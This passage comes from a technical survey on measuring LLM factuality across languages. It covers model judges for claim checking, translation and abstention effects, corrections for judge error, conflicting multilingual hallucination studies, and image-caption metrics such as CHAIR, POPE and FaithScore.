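Shah then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, and changing details in the most similar sentences. Each method had a milder (40%) and a more severe (70%) version.

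Changing details, which Shah calls a misleading edit, lowered accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80.00% with the original articles to 22.11% with the milder edit and 16.84% with the more severe one. In German it fell from 70.53% to 24.21%. Deleting relevant sentences lowered accuracy much less. Llama still reached 55.79% in English after the milder deletion.

Shah treats these drops as failures, which is reasonable for a system meant to detect misinformation. But part of the drop may be correct behaviour for a judge that has to decide whether a source supports a claim. If an edit changes a passage so that it no longer refutes the claim, a judge that follows the passage should stop answering "refuted". DeepSeek R1 rated the models' explanations for logic, use of the given evidence and neutrality, and its ratings are consistent with this. Llama's English rating fell only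 from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the more severe edit. The result is therefore better evidence that an unreliable source can do harm than that the models judge poorly.

The labels limit what the test can show about the judges. None of the claims was true, and 181 of the 190 English ones were labelled "refuted", so a model that always answered "refuted" would have been right on 95% of them. The scoring is also unclear, because Shah describes counting only refuted claims, of which German has 109, but the percentages fit whole numbers of claims out of 190. The sets also differ in their mix of labels, so the gap between English and Romanian (80% against 18% for Llama with the original articles) may not come entirely from the language.

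### Claims from real answers

Few of these tests used claims that a language model had made while answering a question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese set of such claims in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Eleven models answered 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The answers yielded 1,913 claims. Human annotators recorded whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim and how important the claim was to the question.

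All six models tested as judges were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so overall accuracy mostly reflected performance on the supplementary ones. An evaluator who chose a judge by overall accuracy could end up with one that does worst on the claims users care about most.

The judges also did worse when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All four open models among them did worse when they were given the original question and the full answer along with the claim. This is a problem in languages that drop pronouns, where the surrounding answer may be the only way to tell who a claim is about. If the reference is resolved during claim extraction, the judge doesn't need that extra text.

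It is uncertain how far the results in this section apply to the leading models of 2026. The strongest commercial judges in the first three studies were GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Shah tested only small models. Singh and colleagues' test of Grok 4.3 offers some evidence about a newer model, but the model's score with web search depends on both how well it finds evidence and how well it judges that evidence. The older judges' error rates are out of date, but they are still a reason to test a new judge in each language before relying on it.

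### Remedies

Fu and Liu took the majority verdict of three judge models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya. They tested this on five tasks with two kinds of scoring. In eight of these ten cases, the majority verdict was more consistent between languages than the least consistent judge. They don't compare it with the most consistent judge, but their results show that it beat that judge in only two cases. Voting is useful for an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best, but it cannot remove an error that most of the judges share, such as a tendency to accept false statements in Korean.

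**English instructions.** Evaluators often write the judge's instructions in English, whatever the language of the answer. Mehrabi and colleagues compared this with other approaches, using four open judges, 27 languages and more than a million ratings from 1 to 5. Most of the rated texts were correct references, so a higher rating was usually more accurate. When the instructions were in the language of the text instead of English, Gemma 3 27B's ratings rose by an average of 0.83 points, while Aya's fell by an average of 0.32 overall and 2.16 in Yoruba. Gemma's ratings were unusually low with English instructions, and native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some languages.

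For translations involving African languages, where human ratings were available, Aya's correlation with those ratings was 0.33 with English instructions and 0.22 with local-language ones. The other three judges' correlations were 0.02 to 0.05 higher with local-language instructions. English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, but the best choice depends on the judge. Asking the judge for a short explanation may also help. In Fu and Liu's test with graded answers about passages, this raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.25 to 0.32.

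**Translated claims.** Translation helped weaker judges more than stronger ones in Kim and colleagues' study. Shah also had GPT-4o-mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English. With undamaged evidence, the accuracy of the two models changed as follows (in %):

| | Greek | Greek translated | Romanian | Romanian translated | English claims, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.74 | 64.21 | 17.89 | 50.53 | 80.00 |
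| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.84 | 51.05 | 34.21 | 42.63 | 58.42 |

Translation did not change the content of the claims, so language alone made a large difference to Llama's results. But because nearly all the Greek and Romanian claims were labeled "refuted", the gains mainly show that the models chose that verdict more often. They might also have rejected more true claims.

Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the text first lowered three of four judges' correlation with human ratings, compared with giving instructions in either English or the local language. This is weak evidence against translation in claim checking, because the judges rated the quality of the text itself, which translation alters, while claim checking only requires the translation to preserve the claim's meaning.

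Fine-tuning a judge on labelled claims helps most in the languages it was trained on. The judge that Kumar and colleagues trained for SEEK did less than half as well on unfamiliar languages and websites as on familiar ones. In Azime and colleagues' tests, giving one model three worked examples appears to have helped it more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needs labelled claims in each language, and low-resource languages have the fewest. An evaluator with only a few hundred labelled claims may do better to use them to test the judge than to train it.

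### Validation in each language

Researchers often skip such tests in the languages where they are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges for several languages or for low-resource ones. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One paper built a dialogue judge for five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English. Eight papers made no direct check, and three of these used judges on answers in low-resource languages. Fifteen relied on a single family of models, usually GPT.

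A useful validation sample needs enough supported and unsupported claims. Suppose native speakers label 200 claims in one language and find 140 supported and 60 unsupported. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of the unsupported claims, the margin of error on that rate is about ten points either way, because the estimate depends on only 60 claims. If the model under test is very accurate, a random sample may contain hardly any unsupported claims. A sample of 200 claims from GPT-4's Spanish biographies would include only about five that lacked support on the internet. The evaluator then has to add claims from weaker models or write false ones, for example by changing a date or a name.

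The annotators should see the same passages as the judge. If they search the whole internet instead, a judge that correctly finds no support in a short Bengali article will appear to be wrong.

### Human verdicts on claims

Human labels are expensive and need rules. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for the average answer, which has 11 claims. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten web pages from a list of approved websites. The list covers government, universities, companies and news organisations, and leaves out two fact-checking sites whose articles might have revealed the verdict.

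The annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and another found none, the verdict with evidence took precedence. This rule makes sense when an annotator may have overlooked a passage, but it also lets one person's misreading decide the label.

As a check, two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The additional annotators received the passage behind the original verdict, so the check did not test whether they would have found the same evidence. Native speakers in Kim and colleagues' study also agreed well, though not always. Because even careful human annotators sometimes disagree, an evaluator should not expect a model judge to match their labels perfectly.

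### Human verdicts on whole answers

Journalists rated whole answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated and the BBC led. The journalists came from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The EBU's announcement (2025) lists criteria including accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context.

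The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, and the other assistants had less than half that rate. The results were somewhat better than those of an earlier BBC study.

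Several of these criteria apply only to a whole answer. Suppose an assistant correctly reports that an election commission ordered a recount but omits that a court stopped it the next day. Every claim in the answer is true, so its factual precision is 1.0, but a reader will wrongly believe that the recount went ahead. Splitting the answer into claims would also hide a missing attribution, or an opinion presented as the broadcaster's own reporting.

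The percentages are therefore not comparable with factual precision, even for accuracy alone. If a model has a factual precision of 98%, each of its answers contains ten claims, and errors are independent, about 18% of its answers will contain at least one false claim. The 45% figure is even less comparable because it also counts problems with sourcing and context.

The EBU concludes that the assistants misrepresent news in every language and country tested. The study is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but comparing languages is harder. With 3,000 answers, 14 languages and four assistants, each assistant has an average of about 54 answers per language. For a rate near 50%, chance alone can shift the result by about 13 percentage points either way. Newsrooms may also differ in what they consider a significant problem, and a stricter group of journalists would make the assistants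 look worse in its language. Having journalists from several countries rate the same translated answers would help measure that difference.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome. The EBU report argues that publishers need more control over how assistants use their content, and the journalists were assessing products that compete with their employers for readers. This does not make their verdicts wrong, and they are well qualified to recognise a misquoted news story, but a check by raters without that interest would make the results more convincing, particularly for sourcing and context, which take more judgement to assess than a wrong date.

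## Comparing scores between languages

In 2024, Shafayat and colleagues used Multi-FAct to score GPT-4's biographies of national leaders and found a factual precision of 0.62 in English and 0.49 in Chinese. The model may have made more false claims in Chinese, but translation errors, differences in answer length, or more mistakes by the judge could also have lowered the Chinese score. In other studies, a source with poor coverage may also lower the score. A lower score shows that a model is less truthful in one language only if the gap is larger than these effects could produce.

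The biographies were of the people who led each country in 2015, and English Wikipedia was the source for every language. These are the scores of five of the eight models tested:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
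| French | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Swahili | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Arabic | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The writing system fits this pattern better than the amount of text available in a language. All eight models scored higher in Swahili than in Chinese, even though far more text is available in Chinese. For seven of the eight, every language in the Latin alphabet scored higher than every language in another script, and for GPT-4o the lowest Latin-alphabet score was about the same as the highest score in another script. Names may be the reason. A president's name can be spelled much the same in Swahili as in English, but in Korean the model has to recognise it in another script and the translator has to convert it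 back. A low score is fair if the model fails to recognise the name, but if the translator fails to convert it, the error is in the evaluation.

The round-trip translation test described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much of a score gap comes from translation. Translation lowered Chinese scores by about five points relative to English, which leaves more than half of GPT-4's 13-point gap unexplained. In Bengali, translation lowered scores by about four points and the gap is only three or four, so the gap is almost no evidence about the model.

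### Length and number of claims

Shafayat and colleagues report that models are consistently more accurate in English and give more facts. The table clearly shows the difference in the number of facts but does not support the claim about accuracy. GPT-4's Bengali answers were nearly as precise as its English ones but shorter, so they gave readers fewer facts.

Shorter answers can also raise a score, because precision tends to fall towards the end of a biography. Suppose that in both languages 90% of a model's first ten claims are supported, 70% of the next ten and 50% of the ten after that. If the model writes thirty claims in English but only ten in Bengali, it scores 0.7 in English and 0.9 in Bengali, even with the same knowledge in both. Comparing only the first ten claims of each answer would remove this difference.

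The FActScore software has an optional penalty for short answers, which is not part of the definition that Min and colleagues give in their paper. If an answer has *n* claims and *n* is no larger than a threshold *g*, the software multiplies its score by

$$\exp\left(1 - \frac{g}{n}\right)$$

The default threshold is 10, according to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. An answer with five claims, all supported, would therefore score exp(1 − 10/5) = 0.37 instead of 1. With eight claims, all supported, it would score 0.78, and with three, 0.10.

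Chataigner and colleagues print the penalty as exp((1 − *g*)/*n*), which would reduce the five-claim answer's score to 0.17. This is probably a misprint, because a perfect answer would then score 0.41 with ten claims and 1 with eleven, whereas the first formula reaches 1 at ten.

The penalty also makes the score depend on how finely the extractor splits sentences. If an English extractor splits a fully supported text into ten claims and a Bengali extractor splits the same content into only seven, the text scores 1 in English and 0.65 in Bengali. For comparisons between languages, it is safer to switch the penalty off and report the number of supported claims next to the precision.

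### Abstentions and answers in the wrong language

FActScore leaves out abstentions, so a model can improve its average by declining the hard prompts. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and declined 14% of the prompts, while InstructGPT, an older model, scored 42.5% and declined almost none. Counting every abstention as zero would lower the scores to 50.0% and 42.3% and cut the gap in half.

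A model can score higher in one language than in another because it declines more of the hard prompts there. Suppose a test asks about 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones, and a model's precision is 0.9 on the famous people and 0.5 on the obscure ones. If the model answers every prompt in English, it scores 0.7. If it declines to answer about 40 of the obscure people in Tamil, it scores 0.83 there, although it knows no more in Tamil than in English. On the 60 people it answers about in both languages, the two scores are equal. An evaluator can report this matched comparison together with the abstention rate in each language. Counting abstentions as zero is harsher, since it gives "I don't know" the same score as an answer in which every claim is false.

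The evaluation also has to recognise abstentions in each language. A rule that matches English phrases will miss a refusal in Tamil, and the extractor may then turn the refusal into claims.

Models sometimes answer in the wrong language. Chataigner and colleagues used software to identify the language of each biography and discarded any in the wrong language. They also discarded texts with fewer than 20 distinct words, which mostly repeated the same words endlessly. Between 71% and 95% of answers passed, depending on the model and prompt. When they first prompted the Llama 3 models in languages other than English, only 22% passed because the models tended to reply in English. Adding an instruction such as "in French", written in French, raised the share to 88% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger one.

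Few of the answers meant to be in Malay or Javanese passed the language check, so the scores for these languages cover only an unusual minority of answers. Some of the rejected answers may have been acceptable, because software can confuse Malay with Indonesian, a very similar language. The Llama models often wrote Japanese in Roman letters, and those answers also failed.

How to treat a wrong-language answer depends on the purpose of the test. An accurate English biography is useless to someone who reads only Javanese, but it is evidence that the model knows the facts. Reporting the share of wrong-language answers separately preserves information about both the model's usefulness to readers and its knowledge.

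### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that is less reliable in one language can create a gap in scores by itself. Suppose the source supports 80% of a model's claims in each of two languages. In the first, the judge accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 90% of unsupported ones, so the reported score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. In the second, both rates are 80%, so the reported score is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68, ten points lower.

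An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. With *q* as the reported score, and *a* and *b* again as the rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance, the true share of supported claims is

$$s = \frac{q - b}{1 - a - b}$$

This gives (0.78 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.80 for the first language and (0.68 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.20) = 0.80 for the second. Epidemiologists correct the results of imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way.

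Both rates have to come from claims that native speakers have labelled in each language, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. As an approximation,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + (1-s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

The denominator shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. Suppose that in each of two languages, a judge scores 2,000 claims and native speakers label another 200, of which 160 are supported and 40 are not. The margin of error is about two points in both languages before the correction, but afterwards it is about four points for the better judge and ten for the worse one. The two languages would then have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. Halving the margins would take roughly four times as many labels. Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, which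 makes the real margins wider.

If the 200 labelled claims are a random sample of the answers under test, the human verdicts alone estimate the score to within about 5.5 points, which is more precise than the corrected score from the worse judge. The correction is most useful when one set of labels can be reused for many models, but reusing them assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. A judge that is misled by fluent writing, for instance, would wrongly accept more claims from models that write more fluently.

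### Three conflicting studies

Studies disagree on whether models are less truthful in low-resource languages. Chataigner and colleagues found a large gap. Six open models, from the Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 families, wrote biographies of 485 people in 19 languages, three times each with differently worded prompts. The researchers paired prompts and sources in three ways. Average factual precision in per cent was as follows, with the number of claims per answer in brackets:

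| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local prompt, local Wikipedia | 70.3 (103) | 58.5 (65) | 47.8 (49) | 44.4 (53) |
| Local prompt, English Wikipedia | 71.8 (82) | 69.3 (73) | 61.3 (59) | 47.6 (34) |
| English prompt, English Wikipedia | 73.7 (79) | 70.2 (68) | 64.7 (54) | 56.9 (38) |

The middle row best reflects the models' performance, because the prompt is in the user's language and the evaluator works in English throughout. Precision falls by 24 points from English to the low-resource group. Answers are also shorter in that group, so the number of supported claims per answer falls further, from about 59 to about 16.

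The three rows in the English column describe nearly the same test, yet the number of claims ranges from 79 to 103, so small differences in claim counts mean little. Results within the low-resource group also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points in the middle row.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such pattern. They tested 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from 25,685 articles in the Wikipedia editions in those languages. A detector compared each answer with the article and, instead of extracting claims, marked the tokens (words or pieces of words) it classified as false or unsupported.

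The researchers then corrected for the detector's errors. If it marks *H* of *N* tokens, has precision *P* (the share of marked tokens that really are errors) and recall *R* (the share of errors that it marks), the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

The lowest average rate of false tokens was 5.8%, in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. The highest was 16.8%, in Hebrew. Rates did not correlate with the size of a language's Wikipedia or with its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, which led to more false tokens in total but not to a higher rate.

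Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Chataigner and colleagues. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, measures faithfulness. The model has to answer a question from a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer word for word. To train detectors, GPT-5-mini rewrote correct answers so that they contained errors. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the detector marked, followed by the percentage of answers with at least one marked token:

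| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Cogito 32B | Cogito 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 / 7 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 |
| German | 9 / 17 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| Danish | 17 / 52 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 13 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 8 |
| Icelandic | 36 / 60 | 17 / 26 | 20 / 27 | 18 / 18 | 15 / 19 |

All five models did worst in Icelandic and best in English. With only four languages, however, it is hard to tell whether the amount of training text or some other difference explains the low Icelandic scores.

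### How the methods could produce the conflict

The most important difference is probably the choice of questions. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, and most of those people were American or otherwise internationally famous. A model's training data may include a great deal about them in English and little in Tamil. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took their Sindhi questions from Sindhi articles, so the questions covered subjects that people had written about in Sindhi. The Sindhi questions may also have been easier or harder than the Hebrew ones. A model can be bad at recalling American biographies in a low-resource language and still do reasonably well on local subjects.

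Scores also depend on whether errors are counted by token or by claim. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens makes ten claims, three of them false, and each error affects three tokens, such as those of a year or a surname. The token error rate is 9%, and factual precision is 0.7. If the model pads the same ten claims with 50 tokens of general remarks, the token error rate falls to 6% but factual precision stays the same. Vague answers in a low-resource language could therefore have a low token error rate without being more accurate.

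Token rates are not comparable even between the two studies that use them. In Icelandic, the detector marked 18% of Cogito 32B's tokens and marked at least one token in 18% of its answers. Unless those answers were unusually long, it must have marked nearly every token in them. This can easily happen when answers are only a few words long, but not when they are several paragraphs.

Both detectors also have weaknesses that could push the results in opposite directions. The correction that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use depends on the detector's precision, which changes with how common errors are. GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors into their test texts, so errors were probably more common there than in ordinary answers. For example, a detector that finds 70% of false tokens and wrongly marks 5% of the others has a precision of 0.86 in test texts where 30% of tokens are false. Applying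 that precision to languages with true error rates of 5% and 15% gives estimates of 10% and 18%, so a threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The correction based on *a* and *b* avoids this problem because neither rate depends on how many claims are false.

Human annotators checked the test texts in only five of the 30 languages, all high-resource. For three models in these languages, error rates based on the human labels correlated at 0.83 with those based on GPT-4's labels. But using the human labels raised the Arabic estimates by about 10% of their value and lowered the Russian ones by about 15%. Shifts like these could hide a moderate relationship between a language's error rate and its resources, and nobody has measured them in Sindhi.

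Thoresen and Smart made no correction, and they acknowledge that their detector may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. They report that it labelled about 90% of test tokens correctly in Danish and German, but give no figure for Icelandic. If the Icelandic detector found 80% of false tokens and wrongly marked 12% of the others, a model with 4% false tokens would appear to have 15%. Grammar could cause false alarms. Icelandic names change form with their role in the sentence, so a correct answer may differ from the wording in the passage. False alarms are less likely to explain why Qwen3 0.6B did so much worse in Icelandic than the larger models, since Thoresen and Smart used the same detector for all of them.

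They also suggest that tokenization inflates their results, because models break words of low-resource languages into more pieces. This clearly affects the share of answers with at least one marked token. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a correct answer has a 10% chance of being marked if it is ten tokens long and an 18% chance if it is twenty. The effect on the token rate is less clear, because extra pieces increase both the number of marked tokens and the total number of tokens.

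The gap for internationally known people is the best supported of the three results. At 24 points, it is several times larger than the translation effects measured in Multi-FAct, though those came from easier, machine-translated texts. The study that found no relationship across 30 languages is weaker evidence that models are equally truthful in all of them, because the questions and the detector's accuracy varied with the language. None of the three studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the size of today's gap is unknown.

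### Missing knowledge and knowledge out of reach

A model that gives a wrong birth year in Swahili may never have learned the right one, or it may answer correctly when asked in English. Asking for the same fact in several languages can help distinguish these cases.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, built a set of 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. They tested two small open models on 2,039 of the facts. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 54.2% correctly in nine high-resource languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. OLMo 2 7B, whose training text was mostly English, scored 46.7% and 37.5%. Since the facts are the same, neither harder subjects nor longer answers can explain the gap, although errors in the machine-written questions might explain some of it.

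Qwen answered only 5.3% of the facts correctly in all 12 languages, and OLMo 1.7%. A correct answer in just one language is poor evidence that a model knows a fact, because each question has four options and random guessing would get at least one of the 12 versions right for 97% of the facts. The low rates therefore don't show that the models know most of the other facts but cannot recall them in some languages. Qwen's 5.3% is still far above the roughly 0.03% expected if its successes in each language were independent of those in the others, so its knowledge is partly shared between languages.

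A training experiment provides better evidence that models contain some knowledge they fail to retrieve. Von Rad and colleagues trained Qwen on PolyFact using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus when the answers in all 12 languages were right. They then tested it on separate questions that it had to answer in its own words, after removing facts that overlapped with the training data. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 57.1% in seven languages used in training, and from 35.8% to 44.0% in ten languages that were not. The training had not taught the model these facts, so it probably became better at retrieving facts it had already learned. It may also have become better at giving short answers in the expected form.

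Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, left the models unchanged and varied the language in which they reasoned. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on two question sets that together cover 17 languages. CLIKE asks about facts whose subjects have Wikipedia articles in all the languages tested. ECLeKTic asks about subjects with an article in only one of its languages, and the researchers counted only questions asked in the others. Compared with answering directly, accuracy rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

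| | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 7 | 6 |
| Reasoning in English | 12 | 9 |
| Considering where the fact comes from, then choosing a language | 16 | 15 |

The first row is an essential control, because extra reasoning helps even without a change of language. Diskind and colleagues attribute the difference between it and the last row, about nine points in each set, to the change of language. That probably overstates the effect, because the last method also has the model think about the fact's origin, which could help in any language. The comparison with English is cleaner and suggests that changing the language adds five points on CLIKE and three on ECLeKTic. But English may not be the best choice. When the researchers told the models to reason in the language that has the article, accuracy on ECLeKTic was 51.0%, about 13 points above direct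 answering, although naming that language also gives the models a hint.

The models had no web access and received no further training, so they must already have contained the recovered facts. Another prompt might recover more, so the gains do not show the total amount of knowledge the models failed to retrieve. Even a model that fails in every language may still contain the fact. A person asking in Swahili gets the same wrong answer whether the fact is missing or the model failed to retrieve it, but the first problem calls for more training data on the subject and the second for better retrieval across languages.

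Both studies used short answers. An evaluator could apply the idea to biographies by turning the claims that failed in Swahili into short questions and asking each one several times in Swahili and in English. If native speakers have checked that the questions match, and the model is right more often in English than in Swahili, part of the Swahili gap comes from knowledge that the model has but fails to use.

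## Checking a description against the image itself

When a model describes a picture, evaluators usually check the description against the picture itself. They don't have to search for a passage, and gaps in an encyclopedia can't lower the score. But the judge has to recognise objects, count them and work out who is doing what, and it can fail even when the evidence is clearly visible. The score measures faithfulness to the picture rather than factuality, so a description of a staged photograph can score well even if the event shown never really happened.

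Even a judge who sees an image perfectly can't verify every claim about it. A photograph may show a smile, but not whether the person is happy, what she intends, or what is outside the frame. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore separates objects that the image contradicts from objects whose existence it cannot verify. A picture is better than an article at showing that something is absent. A clear photograph of an empty room contradicts the claim that a dog is in it, whereas an article that doesn't mention a dog is no evidence that there was none.

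### One caption, nine claims

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat holding out bread to three pigeons in front of a large building with no legible sign. A model writes the caption "A woman in a red coat feeds two pigeons outside Rossio station in Lisbon".

| Claim | Can the image settle it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a woman | Yes | Supported |
| She is wearing a coat | Yes | Supported |
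| The coat is red | Yes, unless coloured light has changed its appearance | Supported |
| There are pigeons | Yes | Supported |
| There are two pigeons | Yes, for the area inside the frame | Contradicted |
| She is feeding them | Mostly, since a still picture shows the bread but no movement | Supported |
| The building is a station | Only if something visible, such as a platform, shows it | Open |
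| The station is Rossio | Not without outside knowledge | Open |
| The station is in Lisbon | Not without outside knowledge | Open |

The caption's factual precision is 5/9, or 0.56, if the evaluator counts the three open claims as unsupported, and 5/6, or 0.83, if the evaluator leaves them out. If the caption had added that the woman feeds the birds because she is lonely, that claim would also have been impossible to check against the image.

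### Counting wrongly named objects

Early evaluators checked only which objects a caption named. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a metric for this called CHAIR. It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions and labels for 80 types of object. Software maps the words of a model's caption to these types, so that "player" becomes "person", and checks whether the image contains them. CHAIR has two versions:

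$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences naming an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The metric counts an object as present if either the labels or the human captions include it. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out many objects they see. With only one source, the metric overcounted errors.

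CHAIR exposed a fault in older metrics, which scored captions by their similarity to human ones. One model's caption put a woman with a phone on a bench that wasn't in the image. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one of these metrics, while another caption of the same image that didn't mention a bench scored 0.54. Models trained to raise their CIDEr scores often named more objects that weren't in the image.

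CHAIR could check at most that the photograph in the pigeon example contains a person and a bird, so it would miss the caption's wrong number of pigeons. Its score also depends on how the prompt is worded. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. mPLUG-Owl's captions were almost three times as long with the second prompt, and the share of objects they named that were absent from the image rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT swapped places in the ranking.

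Li and colleagues proposed yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE, has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. When the absent objects were random, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of the questions, and only 53% of its answers were correct.

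POPE takes its correct answers from the MSCOCO labels. *RePOPE* (2025), a study of errors in these labels, explains that POPE treats any of the 80 object types not labeled in an image as absent. If the annotators overlooked a chair, a model that correctly reports it is marked wrong.

POPE avoids the effect of caption length, but it doesn't check anything the model has written. In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) object that a model can get half the answers right by guessing, and that being good at answering questions doesn't necessarily make a model good at writing captions.

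### FaithScore step by step

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, applied claim-by-claim checking to free answers about images. Their method has four steps:

1. ChatGPT divides the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. "The image features a white bird" is descriptive, while "which is likely a swan" is analytical. Only descriptive pieces go on to the next step.
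2. ChatGPT splits these pieces into claims of five kinds: the existence of an object, relations between objects, colours, counts and other attributes.
3. A vision-language model receives the image and one claim at a time, and answers whether the claim is right according to the image.
4. The software computes the share of claims that the image supports.

With *n_i* as the number of claims of kind *i*, *e* as a single claim and *I* as the image, the score is

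$$\text{FaithScore} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w_i^j \, s(e_i^j, I)}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_i}$$

where *s* is 1 if the judge finds the claim supported and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* allow some claims to count more than others, but Jing and colleagues set them all to 1, which makes the score ordinary factual precision.

The first step should remove remarks about mood and intention, and nearly half of the pieces in the annotated sample were analytical. ChatGPT labelled 91% of the pieces correctly. But the pigeon caption has no internal punctuation, so the step cannot separate "outside Rossio station in Lisbon" from the rest. The annotation rules count anything that the image does not show as an error, so the caption scores 5/9. The step can also remove claims that should be checked. The image might well show whether the bird is a swan, but the step removes that claim because it includes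 the word "likely".

To validate the method, three annotators graded 180 answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two early open models, on a scale from 1 to 5. They corrected ChatGPT's claims, compared them with the image and based each grade on the answer's share of false claims. FaithScore's correlation with these grades was 0.48 (Pearson), 0.38 (Spearman) and 0.48 (Kendall). CHAIR's three correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19. Kendall's coefficient is normally lower than Spearman's on the same data, so one of those two values for FaithScore may be wrong.

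This agreement is clearly better than that of the older metrics, but it is too weak to justify trusting the score of a single answer. When Jing and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's claims with the annotators' corrected ones, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Claim extraction therefore caused some of the disagreement, and the judge probably caused much of the rest.

The best judge, LLaVA-1.5, classified 85% of the claims correctly. That is only about 8 percentage points better than always answering "yes", since the annotators found about 77% of the claims in an average answer to be true. The original LLaVA, at 67%, did worse than always answering "yes".

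### OVFact: object detectors instead of a vision-language judge

OVFact, the metric of Wysoczańska and colleagues, checks a caption against the image without needing a human-written reference caption. It uses a language model only to list the objects the caption mentions. Two image-analysis tools then check the image for each object. An object detector finds things with clear boundaries, such as a dog or a chair. A segmentation model, which assigns each part of the image to a category, finds things without clear boundaries, such as water or sky. An object counts as present if either tool finds it.

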